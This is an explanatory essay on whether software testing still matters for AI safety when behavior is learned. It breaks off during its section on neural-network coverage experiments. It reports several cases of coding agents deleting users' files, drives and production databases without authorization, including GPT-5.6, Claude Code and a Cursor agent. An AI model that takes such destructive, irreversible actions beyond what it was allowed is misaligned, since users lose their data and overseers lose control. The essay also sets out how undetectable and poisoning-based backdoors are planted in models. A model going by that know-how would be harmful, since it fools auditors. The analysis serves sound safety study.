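# Does Software Testing Matter Less for AI Safety When Behavior Is Learned Rather Than Coded?

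## What software testing examines, and where an AI system's behavior comes from

Software testing checks whether a program does what its makers meant it to do. It developed around programs that people write line by line. A programmer writes an instruction, and a second piece of code runs it and compares the result with the expected one. If the two differ, the programmer goes back to the line at fault. Hand-coded behavior is what a system does because a person or a coding tool wrote explicit instructions for it.

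Chatbots, coding agents and other modern AI systems get much of their behavior from training. Each is built around a neural network, a mathematical function whose outputs depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Training is an automatic process that repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a body of examples or earn a high score. The resulting behavior is called learned behavior, and no line of code states it. The network can't act by itself, so conventional code has to supply its inputs, read its outputs and carry out any actions they specify.

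People disagree about how this mixture affects the value of software testing for AI safety, the effort to keep such systems from causing serious harm. Some of the disagreement is about facts, and a fair amount comes from using "testing" and "relevant" in more than one sense.

### What the techniques look at

A unit test checks one small piece of code, such as a single function. In *Testing Overview*, a chapter of a book by Google engineers about how they work, Bender gives the example of asking a calculator program to subtract 5 from 2 and checking that the answer is −3. An integration test checks that a few components work together, such as whether a server can store a record in its database and get the same record back. Google's rough guideline is 80% unit tests, 15% integration tests and 5% tests of the entire system.

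Code review and static analysis find faults without running the program. In code review, as Google defines it, someone other than the author reads a change, often before it joins the codebase. A reviewer might notice that a new delete function never checks which folder it is working in. In static analysis, a program examines the code. Google's engineers describe a check on a line of Java that computes a hash, a sort of numerical fingerprint, by shifting a number 32 places and combining the result with the original. This works for a 64-bit number, but the shift does nothing to a 32-bit number, so the number cancels itself out and the hash ignores it. The code compiles in both cases. Google fixed 31 instances of this mistake when it turned on the check. A test shows what happens in one run of a program, whereas static analysis, according to IEEE's *Static Analysis*, covers all possible runs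 and so can catch faults that only rare inputs trigger.

Testing requires some idea of the right answer. A specification states what a program should do. For example, if a program squares its input, the output *o* must equal *i*² for every input *i*. A test oracle is any means of determining whether a given output is correct. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define it formally as a partial function that takes a sequence of inputs and observed responses and returns true or false. The squaring specification gives a trivial oracle, which accepts a response of 9 to an input of 3. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general, no oracle is both. Without a specification, a tester can compare the output with that of an older version of the program, or look for obvious faults such as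 a crash. If these methods can't settle the question, a person has to judge the output.

Coverage is the share of a program's lines, branches or other elements that a set of tests exercises. If the tests run 90 of 100 lines, line coverage is 90%. Bender warns against relying on this figure because it measures only whether lines ran. A test that calls the calculator's subtract function without checking the answer still counts as covering that function.

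These techniques can make a large difference when behavior is coded by hand. Bender gives the example of the Google Web Server, which answers search queries. At one point around 2005, engineers had to roll back more than 80% of its releases because of bugs that affected users. The team's technical lead then required tests with every new change. Within a year, the number of emergency releases had halved, even though the number of changes kept rising. This is a company's account of its own success, with no comparison group, but luck probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

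### The four parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that can run commands, edit files and call other services as well as write text. People write three of its four parts as ordinary code.

Training code prepares the data, computes rewards and updates the weights, which are the product of training. It includes the grader, a program or a second model that scores outputs so that training can favor the good ones. *Don't Mock Machine Learning Models In Unit Tests*, Yan's 2024 guide for engineers, contrasts ordinary software, where handcrafted logic turns input data into the expected output, with machine learning, where the logic is learned from input data and expected output.

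Serving code loads the weights, runs them on an input and turns the resulting numbers into output. Much of this code is routine, but a mistake in it can reverse the meaning of a working model's output. Yan gives the example of two models that judge whether one text is factually consistent with another. Google's version reports consistency as class 1, and Meta's reports it as class 2. An engineer who swaps one for the other and forgets to change the number gets wrong verdicts even though the weights work correctly, an error that a unit test easily catches.

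The harness, or scaffolding, is the code around the model that builds its prompts, parses its output, runs its tools and enforces permissions. When an agent's output contains a command, the harness determines whether that command runs.

### One request, followed through

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy a project folder, and the agent deletes files that the user needed. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the user's message, a list of the available tools and perhaps a listing of the folder. The serving code converts this text to numbers, runs the weights on them and converts the result back to text, one fragment at a time. The text contains a delete command, which the harness extracts, checks against the permission settings and runs. The harness then adds the result to the next prompt, and the loop repeats until the output indicates that the work is finished.

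An AI agent can delete a user's data even when all its code works correctly. The prompt and file listing may be accurate, yet the model may still produce a command naming the folder that holds the only copy of the data. In that case, the fault could lie in the model's weights. *The Day I Asked AI to Clean Up My Project*, an account by a user of Google's Antigravity, a coding tool with a built-in agent, describes a similar loss. The user asked the agent to clear unused files out of a project directory, and it wiped data across the entire drive. The account is unverified, and the loss alone does not show which part failed.

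A harness fault can cause the same loss even when the model's commands are sensible. If a step fails but the harness reports success, the model bases its next command on wrong information about what is on the disk. Adversa AI, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the subject, lists a November 2025 case in which Google's Gemini CLI agent destroyed a folder of files by overwriting each one with the next. It attributes the loss to the harness misreading a failed step.

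Serving code could also be the cause, though this is less likely. It might cut an output short, so that a command to delete one subfolder reaches the harness as a command to delete the folder above it. Training code could be responsible indirectly. If a grader rewarded the model for tidy-looking folders and never checked whether the needed files survived, training would have built the habit of careless deletion into the weights months before the user typed anything.

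Real failures often involve more than one part of an AI system. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a case from November 2025 in which Anthropic's Claude Code tried to delete a directory it had earlier created by mistake, whose name was a single tilde. Its command left the name unquoted. A Unix shell, the program that interprets typed commands, reads an unquoted tilde as the user's home directory, so it ran the deletion on that directory instead. The failure involved both the model, which wrote the bad command, and the harness, which allowed it to run.

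The best-documented case similar to the folder example dates from July 2026. Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare* relates that, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the investor Matt Shumer reported that it had deleted almost all the files on his Mac, and the engineer Bruno Lemos reported losing a production database. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, gave the company's explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces. He said the model tried to point `$HOME`, the setting that tells programs where a user's personal files are, to a temporary directory, but mistakenly deleted the directory it already pointed to. This most commonly happened when users had turned on full access and were running Codex without its sandbox, a walled-off environment, and without auto review, which Techzine explains is meant to detect and block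 such risky actions.

So the error came from the weights, and the harness settings determined whether it reached the disk. OpenAI addressed the problem in the harness, with a revised developer message (standing text in the prompt), a push toward safer permission modes, and extra safeguards. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, an earlier OpenAI investigation, found that the model sometimes deleted a file and re-created it after an edit failed to apply, which works unless something interrupts it between the two steps. The Codex team split the repair in the same way, planning to train the habit out of future models and meanwhile to limit risky sequences of edits.

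### The claim that AI is a different kind of thing

Andrej Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0* gave the shift from coded to learned behavior its best-known name. Software 1.0 is code that people write. In Software 2.0, a person specifies a goal, such as fitting a dataset or winning at Go, and sketches the network's architecture, which defines a set of possible programs. An optimization process then searches that set for a program that works. In Karpathy's analogy, the dataset and the architecture are the source code, training is the compiler, and the finished network is the compiled program. When the network fails on some rare case, developers add more labeled examples of that case and train again instead of editing a faulty line of code.

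Karpathy thought this kind of programming would take over wherever collecting examples is easier than writing rules, but he acknowledged that engineers would often have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't. He also noted that networks can "silently fail", for example by picking up biases from training data too large for anyone to examine properly.

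Karpathy's essay lists benefits of neural networks that make whole families of bugs rare. A typical network consists mostly of two simple operations, takes the same time on every run and uses a fixed amount of memory, so unintended infinite loops and memory leaks rarely occur. Software testing would then have fewer faults to find, aside from the difficulty of using it to examine weights. But this applies only to a single pass through the network. An agent's harness calls the network repeatedly in a loop, and that loop can run forever.

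David Manheim separates AI from software more sharply in *AI Is Not Software* (2024). He describes software as understandable instructions that people write after deciding what they want. Programmers set the test cases in advance, and a program that fails even one is wrong and needs repair. He grants that the code which builds a model is software, but in his account the model itself is a huge set of numbers that no human chose or even saw. It has no specification, and nobody reviews it for correctness or writes unit tests beforehand to establish that its answers are right. Developers try it on benchmarks, often ones made for humans, and expect it to get some things wrong. He compares this to a video meeting, which runs on software but can go badly without any fault in the software.

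A commenter wrote a long rebuttal to the essay, and parts of it are right. Ordinary programs can also fail because of corrupted data or faulty hardware, so not every software failure traces back to an instruction. The commenter also pointed out that people do write unit tests for models. They fix the random seed and the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the output, and then check the answer. This makes a test repeatable, but it still shows only what the model does with that one input. Theory is needed to explain why results on a few inputs carry over so poorly to the rest.

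### Two activities that share a name

Much of what AI companies call testing is behavioral evaluation, which means running a trained model on many inputs and scoring what it does without inspecting how it does it. Jordan, a machine-learning engineer, distinguishes model evaluation, which summarizes performance over a dataset, from model testing, which makes explicit checks. One such check is whether a program that rates the sentiment of a sentence gives the same rating when "Mark was a great instructor" becomes "Samantha was a great instructor". Model evaluation and model testing both run the model and score its output, so both are behavioral evaluation.

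Software testing and behavioral evaluation need separate names. If running a model and scoring it counts as software testing, then software testing clearly matters for AI, but whether unit tests or code review matter remains an open question. The two also lead to different repairs. A failed unit test usually points to a function that someone can fix quickly, while a poor evaluation score leads to more training, a changed prompt or a tighter permission. The two overlap slightly. Yan's check that a score of 0.99 means "unsafe" and not "safe" has to run the real weights, but it mostly tests whether the serving code reads them correctly.

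GPT-5.6's deletions of user files show that evaluation can detect a tendency that a code test could not, though detecting it did not prevent the deletions. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI's system card, its published safety document for the model, had already described a tendency to carry out destructive actions instead of asking the user. Mediafax adds that severe misbehavior of this kind, including deleting data without approval, was more frequent in simulated use than with GPT-5.5.

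### The counterclaim: the code still holds the keys

One argument for continuing to test conventional code is that it can limit what learned models do. A commenter on Manheim's essay used the example of self-driving cars, describing an outer program that checks how confident the models are, whether the current situation resembles their training data and how serious an error would be. The program brakes or takes over when the risk is high. "This outer framework is software," the commenter wrote. An agent's harness, tools and permissions are software too. Jordan agrees that learned logic needs its own tests, but concludes that a machine-learning system also needs a conventional test suite.

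Jer Crane came to a similar view after a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted his company's production database and its backups in April 2026 with one call to the cloud provider. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* quotes him as blaming the industry, rather than any single agent, for connecting agents to live systems faster than it builds "the safety architecture to make those integrations safe". Crane had an interest in defending his own setup, but the interfaces and permissions allowed a single call to delete both the data and the backups, whichever model made it.

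Manheim replied to the commenter that such a system constrains the AI without controlling it. In the folder example, a harness can refuse every deletion outside the project folder, and a programmer can test that refusal thoroughly because the rule is easy to state. Inside the folder, the user wants some files deleted and others kept, and has left the agent to decide which. A permission rule could make that decision only if it already specified which files to delete. Code can therefore limit the damage a wrong judgment can do, and how much safety this provides depends on how much of the possible harm can be prevented by rules that someone can write down.

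### What "less relevant" could mean

The claim that software testing matters less could mean that testing covers a smaller share of what a system does. Karpathy and Manheim make a good case for this, and it is close to true by definition once weights do work that code used to do.

The claim that software testing matters less could mean that testing alone no longer ensures safety. A single harmful deletion by an AI system whose code has no defects is enough to show this. But testing alone never ensured safety, since passing tests did not guarantee that the specification was right or that the hardware would work correctly.

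It could also mean that an extra hour of software testing improves safety less than it used to. This can be false even when the other two claims are true. Suppose an old program has 100 behaviors, all hand-coded, and its successor has 1,000, of which 100 are hand-coded. The share that code tests can reach has dropped from 100% to 10%. But suppose one of those 100 hand-coded behaviors is a check that refuses deletions outside the project folder. In the old program, the check guarded against occasional programming mistakes. In the new one, it protects the user's disk from every bad deletion command the weights might produce, so an hour spent testing it probably does more for safety than before. But if the check is simple and already well tested, another hour of testing finds nothing and would be better spent on behavioral evaluation.

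Someone deciding where to spend that hour needs to know how many faults remain in the code around models, how much damage they allow, and how much work it would take to find them by testing. Neither essay contains these figures.

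## Theoretical arguments about what can be shown of code and of weights

The work needed to find a fault by testing depends on how far a result on one input carries over to untested inputs. It can carry over completely in simple code but mostly doesn't in a network's weights, and some of the reasons apply to any large network, however well trained.

### One speed limit, coded and learned

Suppose a car's controller must brake whenever the speed exceeds 50. A programmer can write this in one line: if speed > 50, brake. Three unit tests, at 49, 50 and 51, catch the usual mistakes. If the programmer typed ≥ instead of >, the test at 50 fails. If the comparison points the wrong way, the tests at 49 and 51 fail, and if the limit is 500, the test at 51 fails. Once all three pass, an engineer can reasonably conclude that the car will also brake at 73.

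The three results don't justify that conclusion by themselves. A beam that has held ten tons will probably hold five, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn against assuming this kind of continuity in programs, which fail on particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than when some measurable stress gets too high. A program that brakes at 51 could contain another line that turns the brakes off at exactly 73. The engineer rules this out by reading the code, which has one comparison and treats every number above 50 alike.

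Suppose someone trains a small network on a few thousand recorded speeds, each labeled "brake" or "don't brake". The network multiplies the speed by its weights and combines the results, and the number 50 appears nowhere in it. It might start braking at 50.3, and then it would pass all three tests but fail at 50.2. It might also stop braking above 180 because the training examples contained no speeds that high.

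A tester could still settle the matter here by trying every speed from 0 to 300 in steps of a tenth, which takes about 3,000 runs. This becomes impossible with larger inputs. A grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ ten-word prompts. Nobody can test all of these inputs or tell from the weights which ones the network will treat alike.

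### Coverage of a network's code

A typical unit in a network multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it isn't. A few lines of code do this for every unit in every layer, and the same lines run whatever the input is. Apart from lines that handle errors, a single input therefore gives 100% line coverage, and more tests can't raise it. A network with random weights has the same coverage as one trained for months.

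A more informative measure would have to be based on the network's units. Each unit is either on (positive) or off (zero), so a network with 100 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of activity, about 10³⁰. A computer that tried a billion patterns a second would need 40 trillion years. The number that can actually occur is far lower when the network has few inputs. If all 100 units are in one layer and the only input is a speed, each unit switches at one speed at most, so no more than 101 patterns can occur. With two inputs the maximum is 5,051. All 2¹⁰⁰ patterns become possible only with at least 100 inputs, and even an icon-sized image has 784. Researchers have since tried coverage measures that count units instead of lines of code.

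An ordinary program with 100 independent "if" statements in a row also has 2¹⁰⁰ paths through it, too many to test one by one. Testers instead test each statement both ways, which takes 200 cases at most. This relies on the statements not affecting each other, which testers can check by looking at which variables each statement reads and changes. In a standard network, every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, so a single unit seldom has a function that can be tested separately.

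### Static analysis and code review

A static analyzer can check the code that runs a model. It can confirm that a layer expecting 784 numbers receives 784, calculate that 7 billion weights at two bytes each need 14 gigabytes of memory, and trace whether a user's password could end up in a log file. Reviewers can check the same things, along with much that analyzers miss. But this code is the same before training, when the weights are random, as it is afterward, so checking the code alone cannot distinguish an untrained model from a trained one.

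Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, a preprint on the software development lifecycle, describes a system's configuration as a tuple (*k*, *d*, *f*, *θ*, *p*, *e*) of the code, the data, the definitions of features drawn from the data, the weights, the prompts and the runtime environment. Behavior is a function of the entire tuple, but conventional testing assumes that the code alone determines it.

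When a company builds a language model into its product, a new model version from the supplier or an edited prompt template can change how the product behaves without any visible change to the host application's code (Zhou, 2026, *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*). If the company reviews its product only when the code changes, nobody will review such an update.

### Hiding behavior in weights

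The weights are numbers in a file, so an auditor could try to examine them directly. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for certain networks, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that this examination would not detect.

In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests the model on cases it held back and finds it accurate. But the firm has planted a backdoor, a hidden mechanism for changing the model's answers. Anyone with the secret key can guarantee approval by slightly changing an application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount.

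One way to build such a backdoor works on any model. The firm adds a checker for digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The checker treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature for it. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's answer, and otherwise the model answers as usual. Finding a valid pair without the key would mean forging a signature, so no efficient tester can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

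This construction does not depend on learning. A dishonest programmer could put the same checker into a payroll program, and unit tests would miss it just as surely. A code reviewer would have a good chance of noticing it. Someone who inspected the network might also notice it, since Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the checker from people who can see inside.

Their other constructions do hide the backdoor from someone who has the weights, the architecture and the training data. These constructions apply to networks with a single layer of units between input and output. In the main version, each unit multiplies the input by a list of random numbers and takes the cosine of the result. Training adjusts only how much each cosine counts in a final sum, and the sign of that sum is the answer. An honest trainer draws the random numbers from a bell curve. A dishonest one draws them from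 a distribution that looks the same but has a secret direction built into it. Adding the key to an input moves it along that direction and shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Each cosine then changes sign, so the sum does too, and a rejection becomes an approval. To tell the two distributions apart, an auditor would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers consider intractable. A similar construction for on-off units relies instead on the assumed difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a random network of connections.

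This theorem assumes a malicious trainer, so it doesn't show that the accidental faults of an honestly trained model are equally hard to find. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result for visible weights a proof of concept. In most real networks, training adjusts the random starting numbers, and it is an open question whether such a backdoor would survive that. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), someone without the key to the cosine version can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides.

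Bogdanov and colleagues extend the idea to networks with many layers. They require a first layer that compresses the input with a fixed random matrix, later layers that don't stretch or shrink distances too much, and inputs that are whole numbers within a limited range. The trainer then holds a secret *z* such that any input *x* and the distant input *x* + *z* produce almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without *z* can efficiently find such a pair. The tampered model is statistically so close to one trained honestly that even unlimited computing power would barely help tell them apart. Language models normally have a trained first layer, so this result doesn't cover them either.

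Another recent preprint, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), instead sets a limit on attackers. An attacker often can't change the weights or the random numbers and can only add bad examples to the training data. The paper shows that a backdoor planted through the labels of such examples can't have the protection of a cryptographic secret. The examples must teach the network a rule for recognizing triggers, and a defender with the same number of labeled examples can learn that rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the network, and the attack fails. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. With an easy secret rule, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together, and with a cryptographically hard one, both stayed at chance. But the defender needs examples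 of triggers, which the weights don't supply, so the result offers little help to a tester who doesn't yet suspect anything.

Programmers can obscure code too, but a reviewer can reject a program simply because it is unreadable. A reviewer who applied that policy to large neural networks would reject all of them.

The theorem also gives a reason to check training code. In the cosine construction, the dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random number generator, which is conventional software. A client with proof that the algorithm and data were right could still receive a backdoored model, and for these networks no practical inspection of the finished weights could reveal the backdoor. The client could block this attack by supplying the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues add that this defense suits a client who is only renting computing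 power, and that protection is much harder when the client also depends on the trainer's expertise.

### What a clean run of tests can establish

If structure can't carry a result from one input to another, a tester can fall back on statistics and run the model many times on inputs drawn at random from its intended use. Suppose it fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials in a row are clean is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

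(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were higher than this, a run with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance of happening.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication, and say it is valid for more than 30 cases. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can claim a death rate below about 3%, but not a rate of zero.

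The same arithmetic applies to an agent that tidies folders, where a failure means deleting a file the user needed. The figures below are for a billion uses a day.

| Failure rate the tester wants to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 |

The last column is a worst case. The true rate could be far lower, but 3 million trials without a failure can't show that it is. If each trial takes a minute and 1,000 copies of the agent run at once, 3 million trials take about two days and 3 billion take almost six years.

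The calculation also assumes that the tester recognizes every failure. If an automated grader misses half the harmful deletions, a run with no reported failures limits the true failure rate only to about 6/*n*. The result applies to only one set of weights. Retraining the model to fix something produces a different model, so strictly the developers must start counting clean trials from zero.

Trials can easily fail to be independent. Suppose a team writes 1,000 prompts and has a program produce 3,000 variations of each by changing names and file types, for a total of 3 million trials. If the variations of a given prompt nearly always succeed or fail together, the team has learned about as much as it would from 1,000 trials. It can rule out a failure rate of 3 in 1,000, not the 1 in a million that 3 million independent trials would allow.

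The other condition, that test inputs resemble real ones, is harder to meet. Littlewood and Strigini insist on it for ordinary software and note that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Developers of a new agent can only guess what people will ask it to do. Use also changes over time, so a model that passed in January can be failing by June even if nobody has changed it. An attacker violates the condition completely. The bank's random checks don't cover applications that someone has altered with a secret key, because such applications almost never occur by chance. Even a failure rate of one in a billion gives no protection against someone who knows which input causes the failure.

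Littlewood and Strigini also reach a pessimistic result by calculating how likely a program is to keep working after *t₀* hours without a failure. If the tester has no other information, the chance that it survives another *t* hours is *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting 1,000 more, and a 9% chance of lasting 10,000 more. In one of their examples, a tester who wants to claim a million hours after testing for a thousand must essentially have believed that figure before testing began, and that belief needs support from something other than the tests.

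### Ordinary code has limits too

Reliability engineers worked out this arithmetic for conventional programs, so none of it depends on weights. Some of their results are as discouraging as anything people have since written about neural networks.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider an aircraft computer whose probability of failure in a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹, which is about one failure per 10¹⁰ hours. A tester running one copy of the system would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure, and a tester running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies because the systems were so expensive. Model developers, by contrast, can run thousands of copies of a model cheaply.

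Removing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli use data from an earlier experiment in which one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed six bugs. At ten inputs a second, the aircraft requirement allows about 3 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. If the improvement continued at the same pace, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

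Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. Testing tends to expose the most frequent faults first and leave the rare ones. In one set of large programs they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard for electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also includes the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

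The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Checking code without running it also has a limit, which Henry Rice proved in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no automatic checker can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

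Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever delete a file. If we add a delete command to the end of a program that otherwise deletes nothing, the new program deletes a file only if the original one finishes. The checker could therefore determine which programs finish and which run forever, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs. So every static analyzer must sometimes raise a false alarm, miss a fault or give no answer.

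Rice's theorem is a poor argument for treating code and weights as equally uncheckable. It rules out a method that works for all programs, but people can still check particular ones, and checking the speed rule takes a few seconds. The theorem also applies less to a network than to the harness, the code around it, whose open-ended loop resembles the programs Rice considered. A single pass through a network always finishes, and its possible inputs are finite, so a computer could in principle answer any question about that pass by trying them all. In practice, the number of inputs is astronomical, and trying them all would take too much computation.

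Butler and Finelli's argument is the more serious challenge to the view that code is safe once its tests pass. But it applies to a tester who treats the program as a black box or has only its record of failures. People who can read a program have other evidence, and whether code and weights really differ depends on how much that evidence adds.

### A difference of kind or of degree

Code's clearest advantage over learned weights is modularity. Programmers can divide a program into parts that interact in only a few known ways and check each part separately, but they have to plan for this. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only for systems whose designers made them suitable for it, and that reliability analysis needs a small number of interacting components whose failures affect each other in simple ways. Much software doesn't meet this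 standard. An old program in which any function can change any variable may be almost as hard to reason about as a neural network, and a change in one part can break a distant one.

Still, programmers can sometimes prove that critical code meets its specification. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, though they could name no problem that qualified. In 2009, a team in Australia finished a machine-checked proof that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, matches its specification. Littlewood and Strigini's main reservation applies to that proof too, because it covers a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which can be wrong about the real world. Nobody has produced anything comparable for a large language model. Alenezi, drawing on a study of software teams at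 Microsoft, describes AI components as too entangled to separate into modules.

Having an exact specification distinguishes code from weights less clearly than people tend to assume. The speed rule has an exact specification whether a programmer codes it or a network learns it. "Delete the files the user no longer needs" has none in either case, and a hand-coded cleanup tool would be just as hard to judge. The missing specification that Manheim points to comes from the task, so giving the task to a programmer wouldn't supply it. Code that replaced a model would often do something simpler, and its tests would cover only that simpler behavior.

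Code and weights do differ in how well a repair can be checked. If the speed limit changes from 50 to 60, a programmer edits one number and can see which other lines depend on it. Not all code repairs are so contained. Littlewood and Strigini caution that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on the harm, and that only a long period of failure-free running can restore full confidence. But a reviewer can at least read the change and follow its effects. When developers retrain a network to correct one behavior, they may change millions of weights that also contribute to everything else the network does. No one can read that change, so developers have to rerun the evaluations, which may miss whatever got worse.

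The difference between code and weights is one of degree, since a tiny network is easy to check completely and some programs are too tangled for anyone to understand. In the systems people now use, the difference is large enough that testers need separate methods for the two. Engineers can choose to keep a permission check down to twenty readable lines, with a known list of tricky cases such as links that lead out of the project folder, but nobody yet knows how to do the same for the judgments they leave to the model.

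## Experiments that apply software-testing methods to trained networks

Researchers have spent about a decade adapting software-testing methods to trained networks. These methods have exposed thousands of failures, but they are much less useful for deciding when to stop testing.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that line coverage gives little information about a network. In most of the image classifiers, driving networks and malware detectors they tested, one randomly chosen input ran all the code. They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of a network's units, or neurons, that the tests activate. A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The single inputs that ran all the code activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, which seemed to leave plenty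 of room for better tests.

Pei and colleagues compare a network to a program whose bug appears only when the input is one particular number. Random tests will almost certainly miss that number. An image classifier might likewise mistake people with red noses for cars, and ordinary test photos would rarely reveal the error because so few of them show clowns. Tests that activate more neurons should reach more of these odd cases. But neuron coverage counts each neuron separately. If one neuron responds to noses and another to the color red, a photo of a face and a photo of a red car cover both neurons, even though neither photo shows a red nose.

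Their tool looks for failures automatically. It starts with several networks trained for the same job and an input *x* that they all put in the same class *c*. It picks one network, *j*, and gradually changes *x* to increase this total:

Σ_{k≠j} *F_k*(*x*)[*c*] − λ₁*F_j*(*x*)[*c*] + λ₂*f_n*(*x*)

Here *F_k*(*x*)[*c*] is network *k*'s confidence that *x* belongs to class *c*, and *f_n*(*x*) is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet. The total rises when network *j* loses confidence while the others keep theirs, and when that neuron becomes more active. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts. Because a network's output usually changes smoothly with its input, the tool can use calculus to find the changes to *x* that raise the total fastest.

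When the networks disagree about the class, at least one is wrong, so the tester doesn't need another way to detect the error. This method misses mistakes that all the networks share. Running on a laptop, the tool took less than a second on average to find a failing input across 15 networks. One driving network correctly steered left on an image of a road but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

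The tool's inputs covered 34.4% more neurons on average than the same number of random inputs, but this doesn't show that coverage helped find the failures. The tool was also searching for disagreement, and that search alone may have found them. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) raises this objection to coverage-guided testing in general, arguing that the failures people credited to high coverage more likely came from searching for inputs that fool the network.

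Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, varied coverage to measure its effect on test quality. They began with two standard attacks, which change an image slightly until a network's output is wrong, and added a term that spreads activity more evenly across each layer. Giving this term more weight raises coverage. They generated 2,095 test suites, with over 200,000 images, for eight networks that recognize digits, classify photos or steer a car. If coverage makes tests better, the suites with more of it should have caused errors more often, contained realistic images and produced a balanced range of outputs.

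| Quality of the test suite | Results with a strong positive correlation with coverage (of 64) | Results with a negative correlation (of 64) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that succeed | 2 | 33 |
| Realism of the images | 1 | 44 |
| Balance of the networks' answers | 3 | 21 |

The experiment counts only successful attacks as defects, so the result may not apply to other kinds of failure. Harel-Canada and colleagues also stress that they found a lack of correlation and don't claim that neuron coverage is useless. They add that ordinary code coverage may not correlate with finding defects either. But if no test has run a line of code, no test can have exposed a fault in it, and a programmer can read the line and write the missing test. A neuron that has never been active gives the tester no comparable guidance.

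The figure also depends heavily on the threshold. In one of their examples, the same activity gives 67% coverage with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75. Failures can still turn up after coverage reaches 100%, according to *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), which cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all of a network's neurons. Coverage doesn't seem to be a good guide for repairing networks either. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that another team used coverage to generate inputs and retrained networks on them, but the networks' quality did not rise in step with coverage.

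### Coverage of language models

Most of these experiments used image networks, but in *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tried seven coverage criteria on language models with up to 7 billion weights. They took 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly and made two sets of altered copies, the first with small changes that left the model's answer the same, such as "How" to "Htow", and the second with changes that made the answer wrong, such as "medicine" to "medicwne". If coverage is sensitive to errors, adding the second set should raise it more than adding the first.

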